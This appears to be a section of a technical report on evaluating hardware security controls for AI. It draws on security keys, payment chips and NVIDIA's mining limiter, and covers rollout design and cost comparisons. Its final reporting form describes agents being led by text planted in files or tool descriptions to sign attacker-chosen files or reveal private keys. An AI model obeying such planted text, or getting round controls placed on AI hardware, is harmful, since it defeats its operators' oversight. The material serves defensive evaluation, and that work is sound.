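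Repeating even a small part of a simulated or emulated experiment on a physical device can reveal whether the model is misleading. A real A100 has no L2 throttle, but its owner can lower its clock speeds or use NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature to limit a program to a share of the cores, cache and memory. An evaluator could run the same matrix calculations under several of these limits and compare the slowdowns with Accel-Sim's predictions for the same settings. Close agreement would make the simulated throttles more believable, because the comparison would test the simulator on restricted chips as well as unrestricted ones.

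Testing resistance to physical attack requires a physical prototype, and people other than its designers should attack it, because designers tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they chose the defences. For the embedded off-switch, a small test chip with 100 security blocks would be more useful than an FPGA if the manufacturer used the same process as for a real AI chip. Petrie argues that the parts of such a chip are too small for most common circuit-editing tools, and that claim could not be tested on an FPGA.

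An outside laboratory could receive the full design and a fixed budget, and record how long it takes to disable the first block and each later one. For a chip with 10,000 blocks, the time per later block matters more. Disabling all the blocks one at a time would take about 27 years at a day per block, or about a week at a minute per block.

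## Evidence from hardware controls already in use

Field data, meaning records of how a control performed in ordinary use, reflect the effects of attackers who choose their own way in and owners who set the hardware up badly. Laboratory tests and models leave out both. Field data can also cover every route of attack, so they may reveal attackers switching from one route to another, which a test of a single route would miss.

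It is much harder to tell from field data how much the hardware contributed. Organisations usually change software or rules when they install hardware, and early adopters are often more careful than others. Many attacks also go unrecorded. For example, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) leaves out fraudulent payments that a bank refused. It reports fraud as a share of spending, but readers cannot calculate an attack success rate from it because the number of attempts is missing.

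Hardware controls on AI are too new to have long records of this kind. Logins, payment cards and gaming hardware do have them.

### Security keys for logging in

A security key is a small device that proves to a website that its owner is present. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) compared these keys with other proofs of identity. The study examined more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts in early 2018 in which Google asked for additional proof, and counted how often the attacker failed to provide it.

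| Additional proof | Automated bots stopped | Phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few attempts |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | 2 of 2 attempts |

The security key stopped every attack, but the wide margins of error imply that it faced only about 15 attempts by bots and 12 by phishers. If text-message codes stop 96% of phishing attempts, their chance of stopping 12 in a row is 0.96^12, or about 61%, so they would probably also have scored 100% on a sample that small. They would have had a 58% chance of stopping both targeted attacks. Google's *New research* (2019) reports that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but it does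 not report how many of those users were targeted.

The users of each method also differed, because Google did not assign the methods at random. It asked for the strongest proof that each account's owner could be expected to give. People who buy a security key are probably warier of phishing than people who never add a phone number.

The better reason to think security keys prevent phishing is how they work. In a common attack, the victim types a password into a copy of the real website. The fake site then asks for the code sent by text message and passes both to the real site before the code expires. A security key instead signs a response tied to the address of the site the browser is visiting. The victim has no code to hand over, and a response signed for the fake site doesn't work on the real one.

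That protection comes from the protocol, and Doerfler and colleagues also emphasize the check on the website's address over possession of a device. Their results for phones support this. Text-message codes and prompts both depend on access to a phone, but targeted attackers got past 24% of the codes and 10% of the prompts. Doerfler and colleagues think prompts do better partly because they show the location and type of the device trying to log in. Attackers may also have taken over some victims' phone numbers, which would defeat the codes but not the prompts.

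Passkeys could separate the two effects more cleanly. A passkey uses the same kind of protocol as a security key, but a password manager can hold its private key in software and copy it to the owner's other devices. Switching from text-message codes to software passkeys therefore adds the address check, and switching from those to security keys moves the private key into hardware. The move to hardware should add almost nothing against a fake website, because the address check already defeats that attack. It should help against malware on the owner's computer, or against someone who breaks into the account that synchronises the passkeys.

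Google's data predate passkeys and cover attackers who were trying to log in remotely with someone else's password. The study therefore contains no estimate of what the hardware adds to the protocol.

### Chips in payment cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who reads it once can copy it onto another card. A chip uses a secret key to compute a new code for each payment, which makes recorded data nearly useless for a later payment.

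The United Kingdom rolled out chip cards between October 2003 and early 2006. Sullivan (2013), in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*, reports that losses from counterfeit cards then rose from £97 million in 2005 to £170 million in 2008. The new cards still had a magnetic stripe, and thieves used copies of the stripe wherever shops or cash machines accepted it, especially abroad. Losses on internet, mail and telephone orders rose from £183 million to £328 million over the same years.

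Both kinds of fraud fell after 2008. By then more shops and cash machines in continental Europe accepted chips, and more British web shops asked customers for a PIN. An evaluator whose data ended in 2008 might have concluded that chips made counterfeiting worse, while one who compared 2008 with 2011 would have credited chips with some of the benefit of the web shops' new checks.

American card networks encouraged the change to chip cards by shifting liability. From 1 October 2015, a shop that could not read a customer's chip had to pay for fraud that the bank would previously have covered. Visa (2019) compared the first quarter of 2019 with the quarter before the shift.

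| What Visa counted in the United States | Fall |
|---|---|
| Value of counterfeit fraud at shops that had fully adopted chips | 87% |
| Value of counterfeit fraud at all shops | 62% |
| Rate of all fraud with the card present | 40% |

The 87% figure is the least useful for judging the chips because the shops chose to upgrade, and some counterfeiters may have moved to shops that had not. The 62% figure accounts for this movement, and the 40% figure also includes fraud with lost and stolen cards. None of the three includes online fraud.

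Gerdes and colleagues counted in-person and remote fraud during the first year of the change, when chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of in-person card spending. The 2015 rate for remote fraud comes from Federal Reserve slides (2018).

| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| In person, per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
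| Remote, per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |
| All card fraud, per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 |

If fraud rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, in-person fraud in 2016 would have been about $0.88 billion higher than it was, and remote fraud about $0.80 billion lower. If chips caused both changes, about 90% of the in-person fraud they prevented reappeared as remote fraud.

But remote fraud was already rising before chips became common. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) examined debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Remote fraud rose from $14.30 to $16.90 per $10,000 between 2013 and 2015, and by less than $2 in the two years after the shift. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had little reason to switch to remote fraud, because fraud in shops was still fairly easy, and that banks and web shops already had tools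 against remote fraud. The 90% is therefore best read as a high estimate of displacement, and the true share could be much lower. Data from a single year before and after is not enough to determine it.

Data covering more years also cast doubt on the fall in counterfeiting. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) separates two kinds of debit network, and *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) extends the figures to 2023.

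| Counterfeit debit card fraud per $10,000 spent in person | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that traditionally relied on a signature | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| Networks that traditionally rely on a PIN | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 | $2.20 |

Chip payments grew from under 5% of in-person debit spending in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, yet the signature networks had about as much counterfeit fraud in 2021 as in 2015. This may be partly because criminals copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a terminal that cannot read the chip may accept the stripe instead. A copied stripe is less useful to them where the terminal also asks for a PIN, which would help explain why the PIN networks had lower rates of counterfeit fraud. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was only about 10 cents per $10,000 in 2021.

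Visa's 62% fall is hard to reconcile with these figures, though they measure different things. Visa's data include credit cards and end in March 2019, while Hayashi covers only debit cards and had to estimate how much of the spending was in person. Hayashi's series is more informative about whether the improvement lasted.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

In early 2021, people were buying graphics cards that NVIDIA had designed for gamers and using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned coins by running large numbers of calculations. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the drivers for the new RTX 3060 card, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half.

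Owners can replace drivers, so people asked whether they could also remove NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, NVIDIA said they could not, because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The company was therefore claiming that the limit did not rely on software alone.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. On 16 March, bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported that one of NVIDIA's own drivers had removed the card's limit on Ethereum mining. NVIDIA confirmed this. According to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, a driver for developers had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations. NVIDIA restored the limit in a later driver,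 but this affected only owners who installed it. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

NVIDIA did not explain in its statements what the handshake checked. If it checked only that the driver came from NVIDIA, the company's own developer driver would have passed. The episode therefore shows little about how well the chip resists attack, but it is good evidence that a chip's protection can depend on its maker's release process.

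A limit on AI chips that depends on firmware or drivers would have the same weakness. Its trusted computing base includes every version that the maker has signed and the chip still accepts, so one mistaken release can disable the limit on many chips. A maker can reduce this risk by signing internal versions with a separate key that ordinary chips reject, and by adding a counter that stops chips from returning to a withdrawn version. A limit built into fixed circuits would not depend on later releases, but nobody could patch its flaws.

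NVIDIA's announcement doesn't show whether the limiter got more cards to gamers. Cards already sold kept their full speed, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* explains, but comparing the limited cards with those older models could exaggerate the limiter's effect, because miners put off by the limit could have bought the older models instead. NVIDIA also introduced a separate line of processors for miners on the same day, so a fall in mining on gaming cards would have had two possible causes.

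### What carries over to AI

| | Security keys | Payment chips | Mining limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A remote phisher, sometimes hired for about $750 per account | Criminals who copy or steal cards | The card's owner |
| Who holds the device | The person it protects | The customer, or a thief if the card is stolen | The attacker |
| Number of devices | Not reported | 521 million Visa chip cards in the US by June 2019 | Not reported |
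| Value of one success | Access to one account | Often a few purchases before the bank blocks the card | Faster mining on one card, or on many if the method spreads |
| Closest AI control | An agent's signing key | Attestation on servers that must work with older ones | Licences and usage limits on AI chips |

The login study applies best to agents that sign files. Sambrook and Sovio's check that a file has the registered hash resembles the security key's check on the web address, since both tie a signature to what the owner intended. In their experiment, the hash check stopped the misdirected signatures and the keystore did not. The login study did not measure the effects of the address check and hardware storage separately. The stakes also differ, because a key that signs software updates could give a thief access to every computer that installs them, which would justify far more than $750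 of effort. Such a thief is more likely to try malware, and hardware storage should matter more against that kind of attack.

The payment data show why fallback modes are risky. Suppose a company releases model weights only to servers that pass attestation, but makes an exception for older servers that do not support it. An attacker could then pose as an older server instead of forging an attestation report. The company should count how often it uses the exception and set a date for ending it.

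The size of payment losses is not a good basis for estimating losses from attacks on AI systems. A bank can absorb a few dollars of fraud per $10,000 and refund the customer, but a refund cannot undo the copying of a model. An average loss rate is also a poor guide when one successful attack could cause most of the harm.

Of these controls, the mining limiter faces the attacker most like that of an AI chip licence, because in both cases the owner has the device and wants to remove the restriction. The owner of an AI data centre stands to gain more per chip than a miner did, and can afford better engineers. But AI chips tend to be concentrated in large data centres, which inspectors can visit more easily than thousands of private homes.

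### A staged rollout with a comparison group

An AI operator can get better field data by deciding at random which sites receive the hardware first. Suppose a company wants to move its agents' signing keys from a separate software service to security chips at 60 sites. It could draw lots to decide which 15 sites switch in each of January, April, July and October. Sites that have not yet switched form the comparison group. All 60 sites keep the same agents and request checks, and receive the same software updates on the same dates.

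Card networks created an accidental version of this design when they gave American petrol stations at least five years longer than other shops before shifting liability to them. Comparing the two groups over those years would help account for nationwide trends, but petrol stations differ from other shops, and criminals could have moved to the pumps. Random assignment would deal with the differences between groups, but attackers could still move from one group to the other.

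Large companies can randomise security measures safely. In 2017 Google added a challenge, chosen at random from nine kinds, to 300,000 logins from familiar devices or networks, and let users skip it after five seconds. Doerfler and colleagues used this experiment to measure inconvenience rather than protection.

The basic estimate subtracts the change at the comparison sites from the change at the sites with hardware:

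estimated gain = fall with hardware − fall without hardware

Suppose incidents per 1,000 agents per year fall from 12 to 5 at sites with the hardware and from 12 to 9 at sites without it (invented numbers). The estimated gain from the hardware is the difference between the two drops, 7 − 3 = 4. A before-and-after comparison of only the sites with hardware would have put the gain at 7.

This estimate can be too high if attackers blocked at the protected sites move to the unprotected ones. Suppose the two groups are the same size and this displacement leaves the unprotected sites with 11 incidents per 1,000 agents instead of 9. The estimated gain rises from 4 to 6, but the company's average is 8, compared with 9 if it had installed no chips, so the real gain so far is only 1. To detect displacement, a company with several regions could protect no sites in some regions, half in others and all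 in the rest, and then compare the totals for whole regions.

The operator would need these records:

- which arrangement each machine used on each day, including periods when someone had switched the hardware off or a fallback was in use
- every known attempt and successful attack, with the route, the date it happened and the date someone found it
- lockouts, false alarms and outages at both groups of sites
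- incidents in the rest of the company, where blocked attackers may have gone
- changes in staff, software and policy at each site
- the same information for at least several months before the first installation.

The main analysis should keep each site in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if the site installed the chips late or badly. Moving the late sites into the comparison group would bring back self-selection, because sites that install on time are probably better run. It would also hide configuration errors, and finding those is one of the main reasons for collecting field data.

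Comparing recorded incidents is fair only if both groups detect attacks equally well. A security chip may produce logs that expose attacks other sites would miss, so better-protected sites can record more incidents. The operator can measure the difference in detection by running the same harmless test attacks at all sites and recording how many the staff notice. Suppose they notice 80% at sites with hardware and 50% at the others. If the records show 8 real incidents with hardware and 6 without, the corrected estimates are 8 / 0.8 = 10 and 6 / 0.5 = 12, so the sites with hardware had fewer estimated incidents despite recording more. The correction works only if the test attacks are about as hard to notice as real ones.

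Even a large operator may have too few serious incidents to compare the software service with the chip. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers copy a key each year from 1% of machines using the software service and 0.5% of machines using the chip. The operator would need about 4,700 machines in each group for a year, by the sample-size formula used for the signing-key experiment. It would need more if one intruder can reach several machines at a site, because those incidents are not independent. Several operators could pool their records if they agree beforehand on what counts as an incident.

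Theft of a leading model's weights is so rare that both groups will almost certainly record zero cases. The rollout can still measure how often the hardware is switched off, staff use the fallback, and the chips lock out legitimate work. Test attacks at the same sites can then provide success rates, since real attacks are too rare to do so.

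## Weighing the gain against the cost and reporting it

An operator who knows how many attacks a chip would prevent still has to ask whether another measure would prevent more for the same money and delay. Cost figures need as much scrutiny as success rates, because a study that changes something else along with the hardware can overstate the hardware's cost.

### A larger server and a slower chip

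The added cost of Proof-of-Guardrail, which proves that a safety filter ran, depends heavily on which server the developer would otherwise rent. Jin and colleagues report an hourly cost 18.5 times that of an ordinary deployment. They compared an Amazon server at $0.192 an hour with a much smaller one at $0.0104, which they consider typical for the same agent without an enclave. The enclave needs the larger server because the filter's entire software, including a Linux kernel, has to fit in memory. This adds about $1,600 a year for a developer who would otherwise rent the small server, but much less for one who already rents the larger server and has memory to spare.

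The enclave also made the filters and the agent's responses 25–38% slower, and each attestation added 98 milliseconds. For a chat reply with one content-filter check, the total time rises from about 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. Attestation accounts for only a tenth of the extra second, so producing it only on request would save little time. The percentages are rough because response times varied widely and both setups called language models over the internet.

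The comparison of signing-key timings is cleaner because Sambrook and Sovio changed only the keystore behind their program. Without the language model that judges requests, a signature took about 10 milliseconds on the emulator and 350 on the TPM. The language model added about 1,060 milliseconds with either keystore, about three times the delay that the TPM added.

A person signing one contract would hardly notice the chip's delay, but the delay grows quickly when several agents share a TPM. These tests ran without the judge, and the measured times appear to include opening a session with the keystore.

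| Agents signing at once | Average time, emulator | Average time, TPM | Failed calls, TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 1.3 s | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 0.06 s | 6.0 s | 0 of 25 |
| 10 | 0.08 s | 10.9 s | 1 of 50 |
| 20 | 0.17 s | 31.1 s | 67 of 100 |

With 20 agents, most calls failed because the agents' five-minute sessions expired before the chip had worked through the queue. An operator could allow longer sessions or put fewer agents on each chip. If the measured outcome is lost service, these failures count towards n, the rate of new failures.

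### What confidential computing costs on a GPU

Confidential computing on GPUs slows the model Llama-3.1-70B by about 2% and badly configured systems by 20–100%, according to *The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents' memory. The survey cites *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) for both figures.

Chrapek and colleagues found neither result on GPUs, where they measured a loss of 4–8% on an H100 running the smaller Llama 2 7B. Their high overheads came from running models on Intel CPUs. With TDX, the overhead was 12–24% when the model ran across two CPUs, and a setting that divides one CPU's memory into zones raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%. With SGX, the overhead reached 230% across two CPUs.

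The 2% figure probably comes from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2.3% loss for Llama-3.1-70B on an H200 and no loss on an H100. The loss was larger for smaller models.

Large slowdowns on GPUs do occur. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a rented cloud machine, and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine that keeps swapping models in and out of memory. The best-controlled comparison is *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which used the newer B200 and changed only whether confidential mode was on.

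| Study | Hardware | What stayed the same | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | Machine, model and software | 0–2% for the 70B model, 5–9% for smaller ones |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Model and software, on two matching types of rented machine | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Type of rented machine and rate of requests | 15–17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, swapping models | Type of GPU and workload | 31–41% |
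| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Server, disks, GPUs and model | 1–3% when well configured, 34–39% with unpatched software |

The table gives each loss as a share of the unprotected machine's throughput. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 18% and 21% because they divide by the confidential machine's throughput instead. Their version is the more useful one for budgeting, since it is the extra capacity an operator must buy to make up the loss:

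extra capacity = loss / (1 − loss)

A 3% loss requires about 3% more GPUs, but a 39% loss requires 64% more.

Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown on a single GPU to the software that serves the model. In confidential mode, each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. vLLM, a popular serving program, sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, so the expected delay was 185 × 12 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose by 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.5 to 6.8. Bundling commands removes most of this delay.

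The 34–39% loss had a related cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. Confidential mode made the GPU wait for the copy to finish. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, the loss nearly disappeared. They tested this mostly on a 72B model, which would probably lose less than the original 8B model anyway. But they report that the fix also brought the time per token on a single GPU back to its unprotected level. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in reporting small losses, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

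Better serving software cannot remove every slowdown. On the B200, data moved from the main processor to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second without it. At those rates, loading a 100 GB model would take about 29 seconds instead of two. This matters little if the model stays loaded, but slow loading was the main reason for the large loss when Martínez Ibarra and colleagues swapped models.

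Spreading work over several GPUs adds further overhead because the traffic between them must also be encrypted. For one large model on eight B200s, performance fell by about 3% for long answers and 14% for short ones. Training on eight B200s took 11–13% longer with a standard number format and 24% longer with a more compact one.

Overhead estimates from emulated hardware can be far off. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, emulated the protection on four GPUs and found that training took 8.7 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. Tuning reduced the worst case to about three times as long. Asad and Grunseid divided the work among the GPUs differently, so the hardware does not explain the whole gap between the two sets of results. Still, an operator who relied on the emulation might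 have rejected a system that is now practical.

Attestation adds little slowdown once the protected machine is running. *EnclaveX* (2026) added an attestation layer to an already confidential virtual machine and found no further slowdown in generating text. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or start-up time, but they found that confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling, which engineers use to find performance problems, and blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card.

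### Costs that benchmarks leave out

Speed tests don't measure the cost of an unpatchable flaw, which may force an operator to replace every chip of one type at once. The operator can budget for this with a yearly reserve equal to the yearly chance of such a flaw multiplied by the total cost of new devices, installation and downtime. In an invented example, a 10% chance and a $100,000 total cost give a reserve of $10,000 a year. Even with the reserve, the operator may be unable to buy new chips when every other customer wants them too.

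To estimate the cost of lockouts, the operator can multiply the expected hours of lost work by the value of an hour, then add the cost of spare devices and a secure way to recover keys. The operator also needs to test whether an attacker could exploit the recovery method.

Somebody has to keep the list of approved measurements up to date and investigate servers that fail. Suppose an operator updates 200 servers every month, 1% fail attestation each time, and each failure takes two hours to resolve. Resolving failures then takes 48 hours a year, and spending one day a month on the list adds another 96. At $100 an hour, this labor costs $14,400 a year, which could exceed the price of the chips.

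Dependence on one maker is the hardest of these costs to estimate. The maker can raise prices, end support or take months to release a fix. The cost of switching to another maker's hardware is a reasonable starting estimate, but it leaves out the harm from attacks while the operator waits for a fix. If the operator cannot estimate the chance of having to switch, it is better to report the switching cost separately than to hide a guess in the total.

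### What the same budget would buy

In an equal-budget comparison, the hardware and each realistic alternative have the same budget and the same limit on delay. For a signing agent, the chip adds about 340 milliseconds. Sambrook and Sovio's hash check, which stopped the substitute signatures, takes less than one millisecond, so an operator worried about substitute signatures should install it first. The language-model judge would exceed the 340-millisecond limit.

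The alternatives being compared have to address the same outcome. A developer could spend the extra $1,600 a year that Proof-of-Guardrail costs on a better safety filter, which might block more unsafe replies but would not prove to a distrustful user that the filter had run.

In this invented example, an operator keeps signing keys in a software service on the agents' own machines and expects ten successful attacks a year. In six, the attacker copies a key, and in four, the attacker tricks an agent into signing something. The operator has $60,000 a year to spend, and all three options meet its limit on delay.

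| Yearly figures (invented) | Security chips | Separate signing machine | Software hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, spread over its life | $15,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Staff | $30,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Reserve for replacement | $10,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Lockouts and outages | $5,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Successful attacks avoided | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
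| Cost per successful attack avoided | $15,800 | $18,000 | $13,300 |

Attackers break the chips in 5% of thefts, and a third of the blocked thieves succeed by tricking an agent instead. The chips therefore prevent a net 6 × 0.95 × 2/3 = 3.8 attacks. The separate machine stops five of the six thefts, but a third of the blocked thieves again succeed by tricking an agent, so it prevents a net 5 × 2/3 = 3.3 attacks. The hardening consists of faster security updates, which prevent 1.5 thefts, and request checks, which prevent three of the four tricks.

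Hardening is the best first purchase here, but the chips may still be worth buying next. Hardening leaves 4.5 thefts. If the new checks also cut displacement from a third to a tenth, the chips prevent 4.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 3.8 more attacks, at about $15,600 each. Hardening hardly changes the chips' cost per attack avoided, because it leaves fewer thefts to stop but also means fewer blocked thieves find another way in.

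When options differ in price, the average cost can be misleading. Suppose the chips cost $90,000 instead of $60,000. Their average cost would be about $23,700 per attack avoided. But compared with the separate machine, the operator would pay $30,000 more to avoid about half an additional attack a year, or roughly $64,000 for each additional attack avoided. Choosing the chips over the separate machine would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did at least that much damage.

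The operator should repeat the calculation for the plausible range of h, the share of attempts in which the attacker breaks the hardware. At the original price, raising h from 5% to 50% nearly doubles the chips' cost per attack avoided, to $30,000. This measure also treats every attack as equally harmful. For model weights, where one theft might cause nearly all the damage, the operator should multiply each attack avoided by its expected loss before comparing the options.

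### A one-page reporting form

A short standard form makes it harder to leave out the conditions a result depends on. This one is filled in for Sambrook and Sovio's signing-key study.

| Item | Entry for the signing-key study |
|---|---|
| Attacker and access | Someone who can plant text in files or emails that the agent reads. In separate tests, someone who controls the descriptions of the agent's tools. Neither controls the operating system or can touch the hardware. |
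| Outcome counted as failure | The agent signs a file the attacker chose, or prints the private key. |
| Baseline | For signing attacks, an emulated keystore with the request checks off. For key theft, a plain key file that the agent can read. The study has no baseline in which a separate software service holds the key. |
| What changed between conditions | For signing attacks, only the checks. For key theft, the place where the key is stored, the agent's tools and the checks. No condition changed only the hardware. |
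| Device tested or modelled | Modelled. All attacks ran against SoftHSMv2, a software emulator. A real TPM passed the integration tests and supplied timings, but nobody attacked it. |
| Counts and 95% intervals | Planted text, all goals: 26 of 144 without protection (12.6–25.1%), 0 of 144 with it (0–2.6%). Key theft alone: 8 of 36 (11.7–38.1%) and 0 of 36 (0–9.6%). Repeated trials may not be independent. |
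| Untested assumptions | The chip resists an attacker who controls the machine. People reject bad requests when asked to approve them. No other tool gives the agent access to the same key. |
| Cost | About 340 ms more per signature on the TPM than on the emulator. With 20 agents sharing the TPM, 67 of 100 calls failed. No figures for purchase, staff, lockouts or replacement. |
| Strongest claim allowed | In these tests, the hash check stopped agents from signing substitute files, and removing the readable key file stopped them from printing the key. The study does not measure how much protection a hardware keystore adds to a well-built software one. |
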